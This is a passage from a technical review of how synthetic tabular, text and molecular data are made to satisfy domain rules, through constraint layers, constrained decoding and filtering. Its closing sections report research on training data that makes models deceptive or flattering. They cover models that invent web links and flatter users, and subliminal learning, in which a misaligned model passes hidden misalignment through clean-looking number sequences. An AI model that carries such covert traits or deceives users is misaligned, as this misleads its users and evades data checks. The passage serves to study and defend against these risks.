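The number of derived rules can grow exponentially in the worst case, but Stoian and colleagues saw no such growth with up to 31 rules. In 29 of 30 pairings of generator and dataset, the layer added at most 0.03 seconds to the time to generate 1,000 records.

The order of the columns can change the result. In the hospital record with an admission on 14 March and a discharge on 9 March, the layer moves the discharge to the 14th if the admission date comes first in the order, or the admission to the 9th if the discharge date does. Both repairs produce a same-day stay, so neither recovers the original if the generator had swapped the dates of a five-day stay. Stoian and colleagues recommend starting with the columns that the generator reproduces best, because the layer then adjusts the less reliable columns to fit them.

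### Either/or rules

The constraint layer can't handle either/or rules such as "at most 2 or at least 5". The Disjunctive Refinement Layer, which Stoian and Giunchiglia introduced in 2025, finds the edges of the allowed ranges and moves an invalid value to the nearest edge. In this example, 3 becomes 2 and 4 becomes 5.

The layer also has to make sure that the values in earlier columns leave at least one valid value for each later column. In one of the paper's examples, x₅ must be at least x₁ and at most x₄, and if it is above x₂ it must also be at least x₃. Suppose the first four values are 3, 2, 5 and 4. Then x₅ has to lie between 3 and 4, but because that puts it above 2, it also has to be at least 5, so no value works. The layer avoids this by deriving the rule that either x₁ is at most x₂ or x₃ is at most x₄. To satisfy this rule, it raises x₄ to 5 before it reaches x₅, which then also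 becomes 5.

Adding the layer also made the data more useful for prediction. Stoian and Giunchiglia trained models on synthetic data and tested them on real data. With the layer, F1 was higher in 19 of 20 pairings of generator and dataset, and AUROC was higher in 17. The largest improvement, an F1 increase from 0.039 to 0.253, started from data that was almost useless for prediction.

Much of this gain seems to come from enforcing the simpler, linear rules. Stoian and Giunchiglia compared the new layer with the 2024 one, which enforced only those rules. The new layer had the higher F1 score in 13 of 20 pairings and the higher AUROC in 11, but only the difference in F1 was statistically significant. On one dataset, the generator WGAN did better with the older layer (0.359 against 0.313), even though more than half of the records it produced with that layer still broke a rule, so removing the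 remaining violations doesn't necessarily make data better for prediction.

### During training or only on the output

Developers can use a constraint layer in two ways. They can build it into the generator during training, so that in a generative adversarial network the discriminator receives generated records only after correction. The training signal passes back through the layer, so the generator learns to produce records that are good once corrected. Or they can apply the layer only to the finished output, which also works for a generator they cannot retrain.

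Both approaches give zero violations, but their effects on usefulness differ. These are the average F1 scores that Stoian and colleagues found across five datasets:

| Generator | No layer | Layer on output only | Layer during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WGAN | 0.463 | 0.462 | 0.483 |
| TableGAN | 0.330 | 0.328 | 0.375 |
| CTGAN | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.516 |
| TVAE | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.507 |
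| GOGGLE | 0.344 | 0.348 | 0.409 |

Training with the layer improved 14 of the 15 average scores, which covered three measures of usefulness for each of the five generators. The constrained versions had a small advantage because the researchers could choose the best of three column orders for each one.

Correcting only the output beat the plain generator in 17 of 30 comparisons, but half of the 30 measured how easily a classifier could tell synthetic records from real ones. In the 15 that measured usefulness, it won six, tied one and lost eight, and no score changed by more than 0.005. Correcting the output therefore made the records valid but not more useful. One likely reason is that the generator wasn't trained with the layer, so it couldn't learn to adjust its other columns to suit the corrected ones.

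### Values that pile up at the boundary

A layer that moves each invalid value the shortest possible distance puts it at the edge of the allowed range. This doesn't always distort the data, because many real records also lie at the edge, including those of patients with a single haemoglobin measurement.

Stoian and colleagues counted the records close to the boundary for three rules, using a band based on 1% of each column's range. For a rule about the position of faults on steel plates, 68.4% of real records were in the band, compared with 16.9% from the plain generators and 64.2% from the versions trained with the layer. For a rule about overdue loans, the figures were 85.7% for real records, 51.1% for the plain generators and 86.0% with the layer. Some generators overshot the real share, such as TableGAN with the layer, which put 75.4% of its steel-plate records near the boundary.

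The result would be worse for a rule with few real records near its boundary. If a generator dates 30% of discharges before admission and a layer corrects them afterwards, at least 30% of patients will have same-day stays, even if such stays are rare in the real hospital.

Developers can avoid having to correct values afterward by changing what the model generates. For example, the model can generate an admission date and a non-negative length of stay, and a program can add them to get a discharge date that never falls before admission. *Constraint-Augmented Generation (CAG)*, from the documentation for the widely used data-generation library SDV, describes such transformations as the library's usual way of enforcing rules. For other rules, the library discards invalid rows or uses an algorithm written for that type of rule.

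### Agents that find the rules

A generator needs written rules to follow, and Zhao, Guan and Liu used language-model agents to write them. An agent reads a description of the dataset, a summary of each column and 100 sample rows, then proposes rules in a form that software can run. The software tests each rule on all the real training data. If too many rows break a rule, the agent is shown up to 20 of those rows and can revise the rule up to three times.

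To test this process, two annotators compiled 42 rules for three datasets, and the researchers measured how well the agents' rules caught violations in new records. With GPT-5.6 Luna, rules from a single prompt with no testing caught 44% of violations of logical dependencies, while rules from the full process caught 97%. For linear inequalities, the full process raised the share caught from 68% to 83%.

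The repairs then run in a fixed order:

1. **Categories.** If a ZIP code and a state don't match, the program keeps the ZIP code and replaces the state.
2. **Equations.** If a subtotal doesn't equal price times quantity, the program can recalculate any of the three values. It chooses repairs that keep each column's distribution close to the real one, then freezes all the columns in the equation.
3. **Inequalities.** The program adjusts the remaining columns together, looking for the smallest total change that satisfies every inequality.

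It measures the total change as

Σ ((zⱼ − xⱼ) / sⱼ)²

where xⱼ is the generated value, zⱼ is the repaired value and sⱼ is the column's standard deviation in the real data. Unlike the constraint layer, this method gives the same answer whatever the order of the columns. The order of the stages does matter, because recalculating a value from an equation can push it back over a limit. When the researchers put the inequalities before the equations on a basketball dataset, violations remained in 24 of 36 settings.

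Zhao and colleagues applied the process to the output of four generators on seven datasets. The repaired tables broke none of the rules that the agents had found and the program could repair. Usefulness, measured by AUROC or by R² (the share of variation that a model explains), rose on four of the datasets and fell by at most 0.042 on the other three.

The largest gain was on a dataset of steel-industry energy use, where R² rose from 0.486 to 0.976. The task was to predict electricity use, which in that dataset is closely tied to recorded carbon dioxide emissions. Restoring an equation between the two probably turned a hard prediction into simple arithmetic, so gains this large are unlikely where no equation involves the value being predicted.

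Data that follows the rules isn't necessarily useful. The *Synthesis Without Training* study also tested GenScript, in which a language model writes an ordinary program that generates the rows. Zhao, Raheem and colleagues, some of whom work for the synthetic-data company Betterdata AI, found that GenScript was the only one of four methods that never broke the Adult table's education rule. But on every dataset, it was the worst of the four at preserving relationships between columns. On a forestry dataset with seven classes, a classifier trained on its output had an AUROC of 0.467, no better than guessing, while the other three methods scored at least 0.894. GenScript reproduces only the relationships that its program includes, and most of the relationships that make data predictive are not strict rules.

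### Constrained decoding for text

A language model writes text one token at a time, so software can enforce a rule at each step. In grammar-constrained decoding, which *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes, a parser reads the unfinished output and lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid result. The software then masks all other tokens, which means setting their probability to zero, and rescales the probabilities of the allowed ones. A finished output always follows the grammar, although a model can occasionally fail to finish, for instance by opening brackets forever.

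Masking can badly distort what the model writes. Suppose 90% of a model's outputs start with A and 10% start with B. Only 1% of the A outputs are valid, but all the B outputs are. Out of 1,000 outputs, 9 valid ones start with A and 100 start with B, so A's share of the valid outputs is about 8%. With masking, 90% of outputs still start with A. The software allows A at the first step because A can lead to a valid output, and later masks force every output that starts with A into a valid ending.

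The 8% is correct only in that it matches the model's own relative probabilities for valid outputs. If A stands for patients transferred from another hospital, and 90% of real patients are transfers, masking gets their share right and 8% is far too low. But masking also fills the transferred patients' records with endings that had very low probability under the model, which is a reason to doubt the records' content.

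*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion at each step as log(1/α), where α is the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens. The distortion is about 0.01 when α is 0.99 and about 4.6 when α is 0.01. To reduce it, the paper proposes having the model write an unconstrained draft first, then produce the constrained version with the draft in its context, so that it gives more probability to the tokens the format allows.

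### Correcting the distortion

To get the correct share, the software has to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the output will turn out valid after that token:

correct probability of a token ∝ (model's probability) × (chance of a valid ending)

In the example, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for B, which is the right ratio. But the chance of a valid ending depends on every possible continuation, and there are far too many to check.

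In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed an approximation called grammar-aligned decoding. Their algorithm records the dead ends it reaches and uses them to improve its estimates for later samples. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues report in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) that it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. In one of their tests, its first 100 samples were further from the correct distribution than samples from plain masking.

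Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead start with an output generated by masking and revise it repeatedly. In each round, the software cuts the text at some point, writes a new ending with masking, and decides whether to keep the new version. It is more likely to keep a version that has high probability under the model but that masking rarely produces. Every version is valid, and the distribution of outputs gradually approaches the correct one.

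Gradual convergence can be slow. In the example with A and B, suppose each round rewrites the whole output and all outputs with the same first letter behave alike. The software always accepts a proposed change from A to B, but accepts a proposed change from B to A only 1% of the time. After ten rounds, A's share has fallen from 90% to about 34%, still well above the 8% it is converging to.

Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, give a method that is exact from the first sample. The model writes freely, and the software discards invalid outputs. As it checks each output, it also records every forbidden token it could have chosen along the way, so that later attempts avoid all of them. They tested the method, CARS, on 1,034 questions that a model had to turn into database queries:

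| Method | Correct queries | Attempts per query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Repeated revision, ten rounds | 56.9% | 10.00 |
| Discarding invalid outputs | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |

The last three methods differ by no more than the variation between trials, but masking is clearly worse. Here the distortion lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, and CARS avoided it with only 11% more attempts.

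CARS works less well when an error appears late in the text. If a rule concerns the twentieth token, CARS can detect a violation only after the model has freely chosen the first 19, so each failure rules out a very small share of the possible texts. Many domain rules for text are like this. For example, a discharge date at the end of a long clinical note may conflict with an admission date at the beginning, and the model can write the text between them in countless ways.

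Two methods from 2026 do more of the computation before generation. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small model to predict the chance of reaching a valid ending from the parser's current state. Training requires 1,000 unconstrained samples for each grammar. On a set of 14 small grammars, their best versions came four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did. They took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while the method of Park and colleagues took more than five times as long. Results on database queries were more mixed, and masking was still the best method on one of the four tested.

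*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model by reinforcement learning while the mask is in place. This improved on masking alone by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and added no overhead when the model generates text. Table generators likewise did better when they trained with the rules than when a program imposed the rules on their output. For diffusion models, which fill in text in no fixed order, *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives an exact method for simpler kinds of rule.

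### Missing rules and wrong rules

All these methods enforce only the rules they are given, so even a repair can break a rule that nobody stated. Suppose a generated patient record lists four hospital visits in total but five emergency visits. The method of Zhao and colleagues treats whole numbers as continuous when it repairs inequalities. If the two columns have the same standard deviation, it changes both values to 4.5, which satisfies the inequality but is impossible for a count of visits.

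A wrong rule can exclude real cases. One of the annotators' rules for a survey on anxiety requires everybody with very high anxiety to have at least five alcoholic drinks, and another requires them to be aged 20 to 49. Both rules hold in that dataset, but Zhao and colleagues point out that they describe a subgroup of it rather than people in general. A generator that enforced them would never produce a 60-year-old with very high anxiety who doesn't drink.

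Developers also have to decide what to do when real records break a proposed rule. SDV rejects a rule if even one real row breaks it, so a single typing error can block a correct rule until somebody fixes the data. Zhao and colleagues allow up to 0.5% of rows to break a rule, which is as many as 210 of the 42,000 training rows in their flight dataset. Some of those rows may be errors, but others may record rare events that the synthetic data will never contain.

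Cleaning a dataset first can hide how often its rows break a rule. Before running their process on a dataset of credit applications, Zhao and colleagues removed 787 rows, 8% of the table at that stage, in which the total number of accounts was smaller than one of four component counts. If those rows had stayed, at least one of the four matching rules would have failed the 0.5% test. The rows do look like errors, but the researchers removed them based on their own judgement rather than the test.

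Stronger generators may also gain less from enforcing the rules. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) examines mismatches between the set of programs the rules allow and the set the task requires. When the two sets matched, constraints helped the small Gemma-2-2B more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B. But a wrong rule blocks valid output from any model.

### Rules that are hard to write down

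Many rules that matter in safety data are hard to express as code. In a simulated office, for example, an assistant shouldn't know about a meeting that nobody has mentioned to it, and a colleague's reply should make sense given what that colleague has read. A grammar can ensure an email has a sender and a date in the right format, but it can't check either rule.

A partial solution is to generate the facts before the text. A program could create a table of who is where at each hour, with a rule that nobody can be in two cities at once. A language model could then write emails from that table. This would keep contradictions out of the facts, but the model could still write the wrong city in an email, so the finished text would need its own check.

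Developers also need to keep norms out of the rule set. Suppose somebody enters a hospital's dosing policy, "No patient receives more than 10 ml", as a domain rule. A constraint layer would then reduce every overdose to exactly 10 ml. The records would all be valid, but a model trained on them to recognise overdoses would have no examples of overdoses to learn from.

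## When is filtering afterwards enough?

Developers can let a generator run without built-in rules and then discard the records that a checker rejects. This leaves the remaining records unchanged, so it doesn't make values pile up at the edge of an allowed range. Whether filtering is enough depends on how many and which records the generator gets wrong, and on how good the checker is.

### Cost, residue and bias

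If a share v of the records is invalid and the checker makes no mistakes, each record kept takes an average of

1 / (1 − v)

attempts. That is 1.7 attempts at a violation rate of 40%, 10 at 90% and 1,000 at 99.9%. For tables, even a high rate can be affordable. Stoian and Giunchiglia timed how long it took to produce 1,000 records. On the loan dataset LCLD, discarding invalid records raised the average from 0.07 seconds to 1.54, compared with 0.14 for their constraint layer. On the house-price data, where every record broke a rule, filtering produced nothing in 24 hours. A long transcript of an agent at work costs far more to generate than a table row, so with transcripts even ten attempts per record may be too many.

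Most checkers also make mistakes. If a checker misses a share m of the invalid records and keeps a share k of the valid ones, the invalid share of the kept data is

v·m / (v·m + (1 − v)·k)

Suppose a checker catches 95% of invalid records and wrongly rejects 5% of valid ones. If v, the share of generated records that are invalid, is 40%, then 3.4% of the kept records are invalid. If v is 90%, the same checker leaves 32% invalid. Running it again won't help if it repeats its mistakes. A second checker with the same error rates would cut the 32% to 2.4%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, and two language models may well miss the same errors.

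Even a perfect checker can distort the data if some groups' records fail more often than others'. Suppose 10% of a generator's records describe transferred patients, and 80% of those are invalid, compared with 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 records, 20 for transferred patients and 720 for others pass the check, so the transferred patients' share falls from 10% to 2.7%. Developers can restore it by generating extra records for transferred patients. If they can request such records directly, they need about 1.6 attempts per kept record, compared with 1.35 without the correction. If they can only sample at random until enough appear, they need five. Neither method restores the kinds of transferred patient that the generator nearly always gets wrong.

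This bias may explain why filtering did badly in the most direct comparison of the two remedies. Stoian and Giunchiglia trained classifiers on the filtered records of five generators on four datasets. Filtering lowered the F1 score in 17 of the 20 cases, whereas their constraint layer raised it in 19. The most striking case was the generator TVAE on a dataset called CCS, where removing the 16.9% of records that were invalid cut F1 from 0.325 to 0.024 and AUROC from 0.858 to 0.522, barely better than guessing. Losing a random sixth of the data should not hurt performance that much. Perhaps the invalid records included most examples of the rarer outcome, which would leave the classifier little to learn from.

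### Why invalid molecules can be useful

The best case for filtering comes from chemistry. Language models can write molecules in SMILES, a notation in which letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose branches and matching digits mark where a ring closes. 4-methylphenol, for example, is written Cc1ccc(O)cc1. A string with an unclosed parenthesis, or with five bonds on a carbon atom, is invalid. SELFIES is a newer notation in which every sequence of symbols stands for a valid molecule, because the decoding rules reinterpret or ignore any symbol that would break a chemical rule. Writing molecules in SELFIES is therefore a form of constraint-aware generation.

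Michael Skinnider argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024 that the considerable effort chemists had put into preventing invalid SMILES was unnecessary and even harmful. According to *The value of invalid outputs* (2024), a summary from his own institute, Ludwig Cancer Research, letting a model write invalid strings improves its performance, and enforcing validity limits the range of molecules it explores. The main result, as described in *Chemical Language Model Linker* (Deng, Ericksen and Gitter, 2024), was that SMILES models produced molecules that matched the training set much better than those from SELFIES models trained on the same set.

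Skinnider's explanation is that the model tends to give invalid strings a low probability, so discarding them removes many of its worst guesses. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which ten are poor guesses, and six of those ten are the only invalid outputs. Filtering leaves four poor guesses among 94 outputs, or 4.3%. With a notation that makes every output valid, all ten remain, and the six that filtering would have removed now pass as proper molecules. *PROFIS*, a separate project on designing drug-like molecules, gives an idea of what these look like. With SELFIES, it produced strained or unexpectedly large rings, long carbon chains and other features that were much rarer with the other notations.

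Deng and colleagues tested whether the result also holds for generating molecules from written descriptions by training the same small model on each notation. Only 49.6% of the SMILES outputs were valid, compared with 100% for SELFIES, but the valid SMILES outputs scored higher on a standard measure of similarity to the correct molecules (0.454 against 0.308). The SELFIES model scored no better (0.303) on the descriptions where both outputs were valid, so the gap can't be explained by the SMILES model producing valid outputs only for easier descriptions.

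Filtering cannot fully explain the advantage of SMILES over SELFIES. Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, gave GPT-4 ten examples and then asked it for molecules matching other descriptions. It produced exactly the right molecule 28.0% of the time in SMILES and 17.9% in SELFIES. About 10% of the SMILES outputs were invalid, but discarding them would not add any correct answers, so the model must also have been better at writing SMILES. Tao and colleagues point out that SMILES is much older and so probably far more common in the model's training data. SELFIES may also be harder to learn because, according to *Bidirectional reinforcement learning neural network for constrained molecular design*, the same symbol can stand for an atom in one place and a number in another.

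### Replies from chemistry

Some researchers accept that SMILES is the better notation but object to discarding invalid strings. In *ChemFixer*, Park, Song and Lee (2025) argue that an invalid string may be a promising drug candidate with a small mistake. They trained a model to repair these strings, using pairs of invalid and valid molecules. In a task with only about 2,100 known drugs to learn from, it raised the validity of the generated molecules by more than 30%, and in other tests the repaired sets stayed close to the original distribution. Tao and colleagues get a similar benefit without a trained repair model by converting each invalid SMILES string to SELFIES and back. This makes every output valid with little or no loss on other measures. Asking a language model to make the repairs worked less well. GPT-3.5 raised the valid share of its own outputs from 88.7% to 96.7%, but the corrected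 set matched the right answers less closely.

Other results favour SELFIES, at least for some tasks. *STRIDE* (2026) describes models that edit a molecule to improve a property, such as how easily it passes into the brain. On that task, with the same kind of fine-tuning, the SELFIES version succeeded in 60.6% of cases and the SMILES version in 49.2%, but only 58.2% of the SMILES answers were valid. If the success rates count invalid answers as failures, about 85% of the valid SMILES answers succeeded. So SELFIES is better if each request gets one attempt, but SMILES with filtering might do better if the model can try again after an invalid answer.

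SELFIES does not guarantee validity in practice either. *BioMatrix* (2026) reports failures in up to about 5% of outputs on some tasks, because the model sometimes wrote ordinary text or ran out of space before finishing. Outputs were still valid more often with SELFIES than with SMILES.

Skinnider's argument applies to other synthetic data only if a broken rule suggests that the rest of the record is bad. That may be true of a clinical note that dates a patient's discharge before their admission, since a model that got the dates wrong may have got the treatment wrong too. A constraint layer would correct the dates but leave any error in the treatment. But when a generator puts a patient's maximum haemoglobin level a fraction below the minimum, the error is almost no evidence of problems in the other columns, and discarding the record wastes good data. This difference could be why filtering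 helped with molecules and hurt with tables, although nobody seems to have tested it. Developers could check whether a particular generator's invalid records contain more errors in other fields than its valid ones do.

### When does less data help?

A theoretical study by Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, examines when discarding data makes a model more accurate. Their model is a simple classifier that has to learn a straight boundary between two classes. The generator labels the training examples using a boundary of its own, which may be tilted away from the true one. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between them, the generator's error rate is

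(1/π) · arccos ρ

which is 0 when ρ is 1 and about 14% when ρ is 0.9. A checker with a third boundary decides which examples to keep, based on how difficult they are and, in one version, on whether their labels look correct.

In simulations, the researchers varied how many of the hardest examples they kept. In three of four settings, the error was lowest when they kept all the examples. Discarding some helped only when data was plentiful and the generator's labels were perfect. This does not mean that developers with a poor generator should keep its invalid records, because the checker in these simulations was only as accurate as the generator, whereas a program that compares two dates is far more reliable than the model that wrote them. The researchers also prove that with an excellent checker and plenty of data, it is best to keep hard examples from a strong generator and easy ones from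 a weak generator.

They use the theory to explain some conflicting results in maths. On a 2024 competition, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples chosen from a pool of 59,000 scored 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the full pool. But on the hardest questions, scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. The datasets in the second comparison came from different sources, so they differed in more than size.

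Filtering can also stop errors from building up when each model trains on the last one's output. Dohmatob and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image classifier on its own labels. Its accuracy fell when they kept every example and held steady when they selected hard, valid examples in each round. Similarly, in the earlier domain-rule example, where each model adds errors in 2% of its records and no real data enters, the checker that catches 95% of errors would hold the violation rate at about 2.1% instead of letting it climb towards 100%. This assumes that the checker misses errors at random. If it always misses one kind, that kind will keep accumulating.

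### Screening safety data with models

No program can tell whether a set of conversations will make a model deceptive, so developers have to rely on another model's judgement. One approach is to predict a dataset's effect before training on it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) contains more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make it noticeably worse in a particular way, such as more deceptive or more likely to flatter users. To find the answers, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and gave each fine-tuned model 200 multiple-choice questions for each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour.

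Leading language models were poor at this when asked directly. Their AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the task:

1. A model samples 100 to 200 examples from the dataset and reports any patterns that could corrupt a model.
2. A second step scores how consistently and deliberately those patterns push towards each kind of misbehaviour. The highest of these scores also serves as a measure of how broad the damage will be.
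3. A simple statistical model combines the scores with two other facts: how often that misbehaviour appeared after other fine-tuning runs, and how often the target model already shows it.

This system reached an AUROC of 0.801 on models and datasets it had not seen. The scoring step separates scattered noise from a trait that a model could adopt, much as the persona explanation of emergent misalignment would suggest. The system relied mostly on the measure of breadth, which correlated at 0.79 with the number of misbehaviours that appeared.

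The system's warnings are still a weak basis for rejecting a dataset. The system was right 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, but the misbehaviour appeared in only about 22% of cases in the original test set. If the system is right 70% of the time for both outcomes, only about 40% of its warnings on the original set would be correct.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to filter individual examples. They took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, and removed those flagged by a classifier that was given the forecast. On the multiple-choice questions, this led to the least added misalignment in all four models, with a tie in one. The results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of conversations at random. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the advantage over no filtering was too small to be clear. None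 of the experiments used records that were impossible but harmless, so it is unknown what the forecaster would predict for swapped dates.

In June 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, published a method for predicting which behaviours preference training will strengthen or weaken. *Predictive Data Debugging* describes running a preference dataset through a model before training and recording which internal concepts its examples activate. The predictions had an R² of 0.9 against what models went on to learn. Goodfire is building the method into a product, so it has an interest in good results.

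Most of the case studies use Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. One group of pairs presents harmful requests as fiction, and the preferred answer complies while the rejected one refuses. Training on the full dataset made models more willing to answer some harmful requests. Goodfire reports that correcting the data or the training prevented this and kept the gains in general ability. To test its method, the company added mentions of goblins to some of the answers. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses on unrelated subjects, and the company used the method to find and remove the cause.

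Two other faults were harder to fix, and Goodfire could only partly reduce them. After training, models offered many more web links on sensitive subjects, and nearly all the links were invented. The models also began to flatter users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although their scores on a general test of flattery barely changed. Filtering out every broken link in the training data might not have prevented the invented links, because a model can learn from working links that good answers contain links, and then make up its own.

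Developers can also trace a fault they have seen in a trained model back to its training data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B to particular training examples, and removing those examples and retraining reduced the behaviour significantly. This takes at least two training runs, but it lets developers measure the effect of filtering instead of predicting it.

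### Traits that pass through clean data

Some effects of a dataset may be impossible to find by reading it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that broke a strict format, then fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60% of its answers, up from 12%. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time.

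The effect generally depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start with parameters θ, and the teacher's training has changed them by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this is towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

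Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Copying the teacher's numbers can therefore bring the student closer to the teacher's other habits. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If the student and teacher have different base models, their parameters have no such relationship, so the argument fails.

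A misaligned generator could write 6,000 synthetic hospital records with every date in order and still pass on some of its misalignment to a model built on the same base. Neither a rule checker nor a constraint layer would catch this, because the records break no rules. The risk matters because developers often use their own models to write training data. They can test a generator's behavior before using it, or choose one with a different base. Dates and diagnoses generated by an ordinary program carry no traits from a language model.

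### Choosing between the two remedies

When a program can check a rule exactly, filtering removes every violation of it, and the choice between filtering and enforcing the rule during generation depends mainly on the violation rate. If 10% of records break the rule, filtering takes about 1.1 attempts per valid record, and there is little reason to build anything more complicated unless the failures are concentrated in one group. At 90%, filtering takes ten attempts, and the records that pass are unlikely to be typical of the rest, so enforcing the rule during generation is usually better. Above about 99%, it may be the only practical option.

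Rules that only a person or a model can judge, such as whether a colleague's reply makes sense, are hard to enforce during generation. Filtering is possible, but the checker will miss some violations. How many it can afford to miss depends on the violation rate and on how much harm the remaining errors could do. If a checker keeps 95% of valid records, it needs to catch at least this share of the invalid ones:

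| Violation rate | To leave at most 1% invalid | To leave at most 0.1% invalid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 91.4% | 99.1% |
| 40% | 98.6% | 99.86% |
| 90% | 99.89% | 99.99% |

If a model predicts readmission from age and diagnosis, wrong dates in 1% of its training records would probably do no harm. A stricter limit on errors makes sense for answers that an assistant will learn to imitate, and for the grader in reinforcement learning, where a model can find a rare flaw and exploit it thousands of times. Because some bad examples influence a model much more than others, the share of bad examples left after filtering is only a rough guide to the damage.

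A team that buys text from a commercial model often can't retrain the model or control its choice of tokens, so it has to filter or repair the output. Repair makes sense when the error is small and the correct value is clear, as with a subtotal that should equal price times quantity. If the error is a sign that the rest of the record is unreliable, it is safer to discard the whole record.

Developers can also use both remedies on the same data. For a synthetic discharge summary, a program could generate valid dates before a language model writes the note, and a checker could then compare the note with those dates. If generating the dates first cut the share of notes with impossible dates from 40% to 5%, the checker that catches 95% of errors would leave about 0.3% of the kept notes invalid instead of 3.4%.
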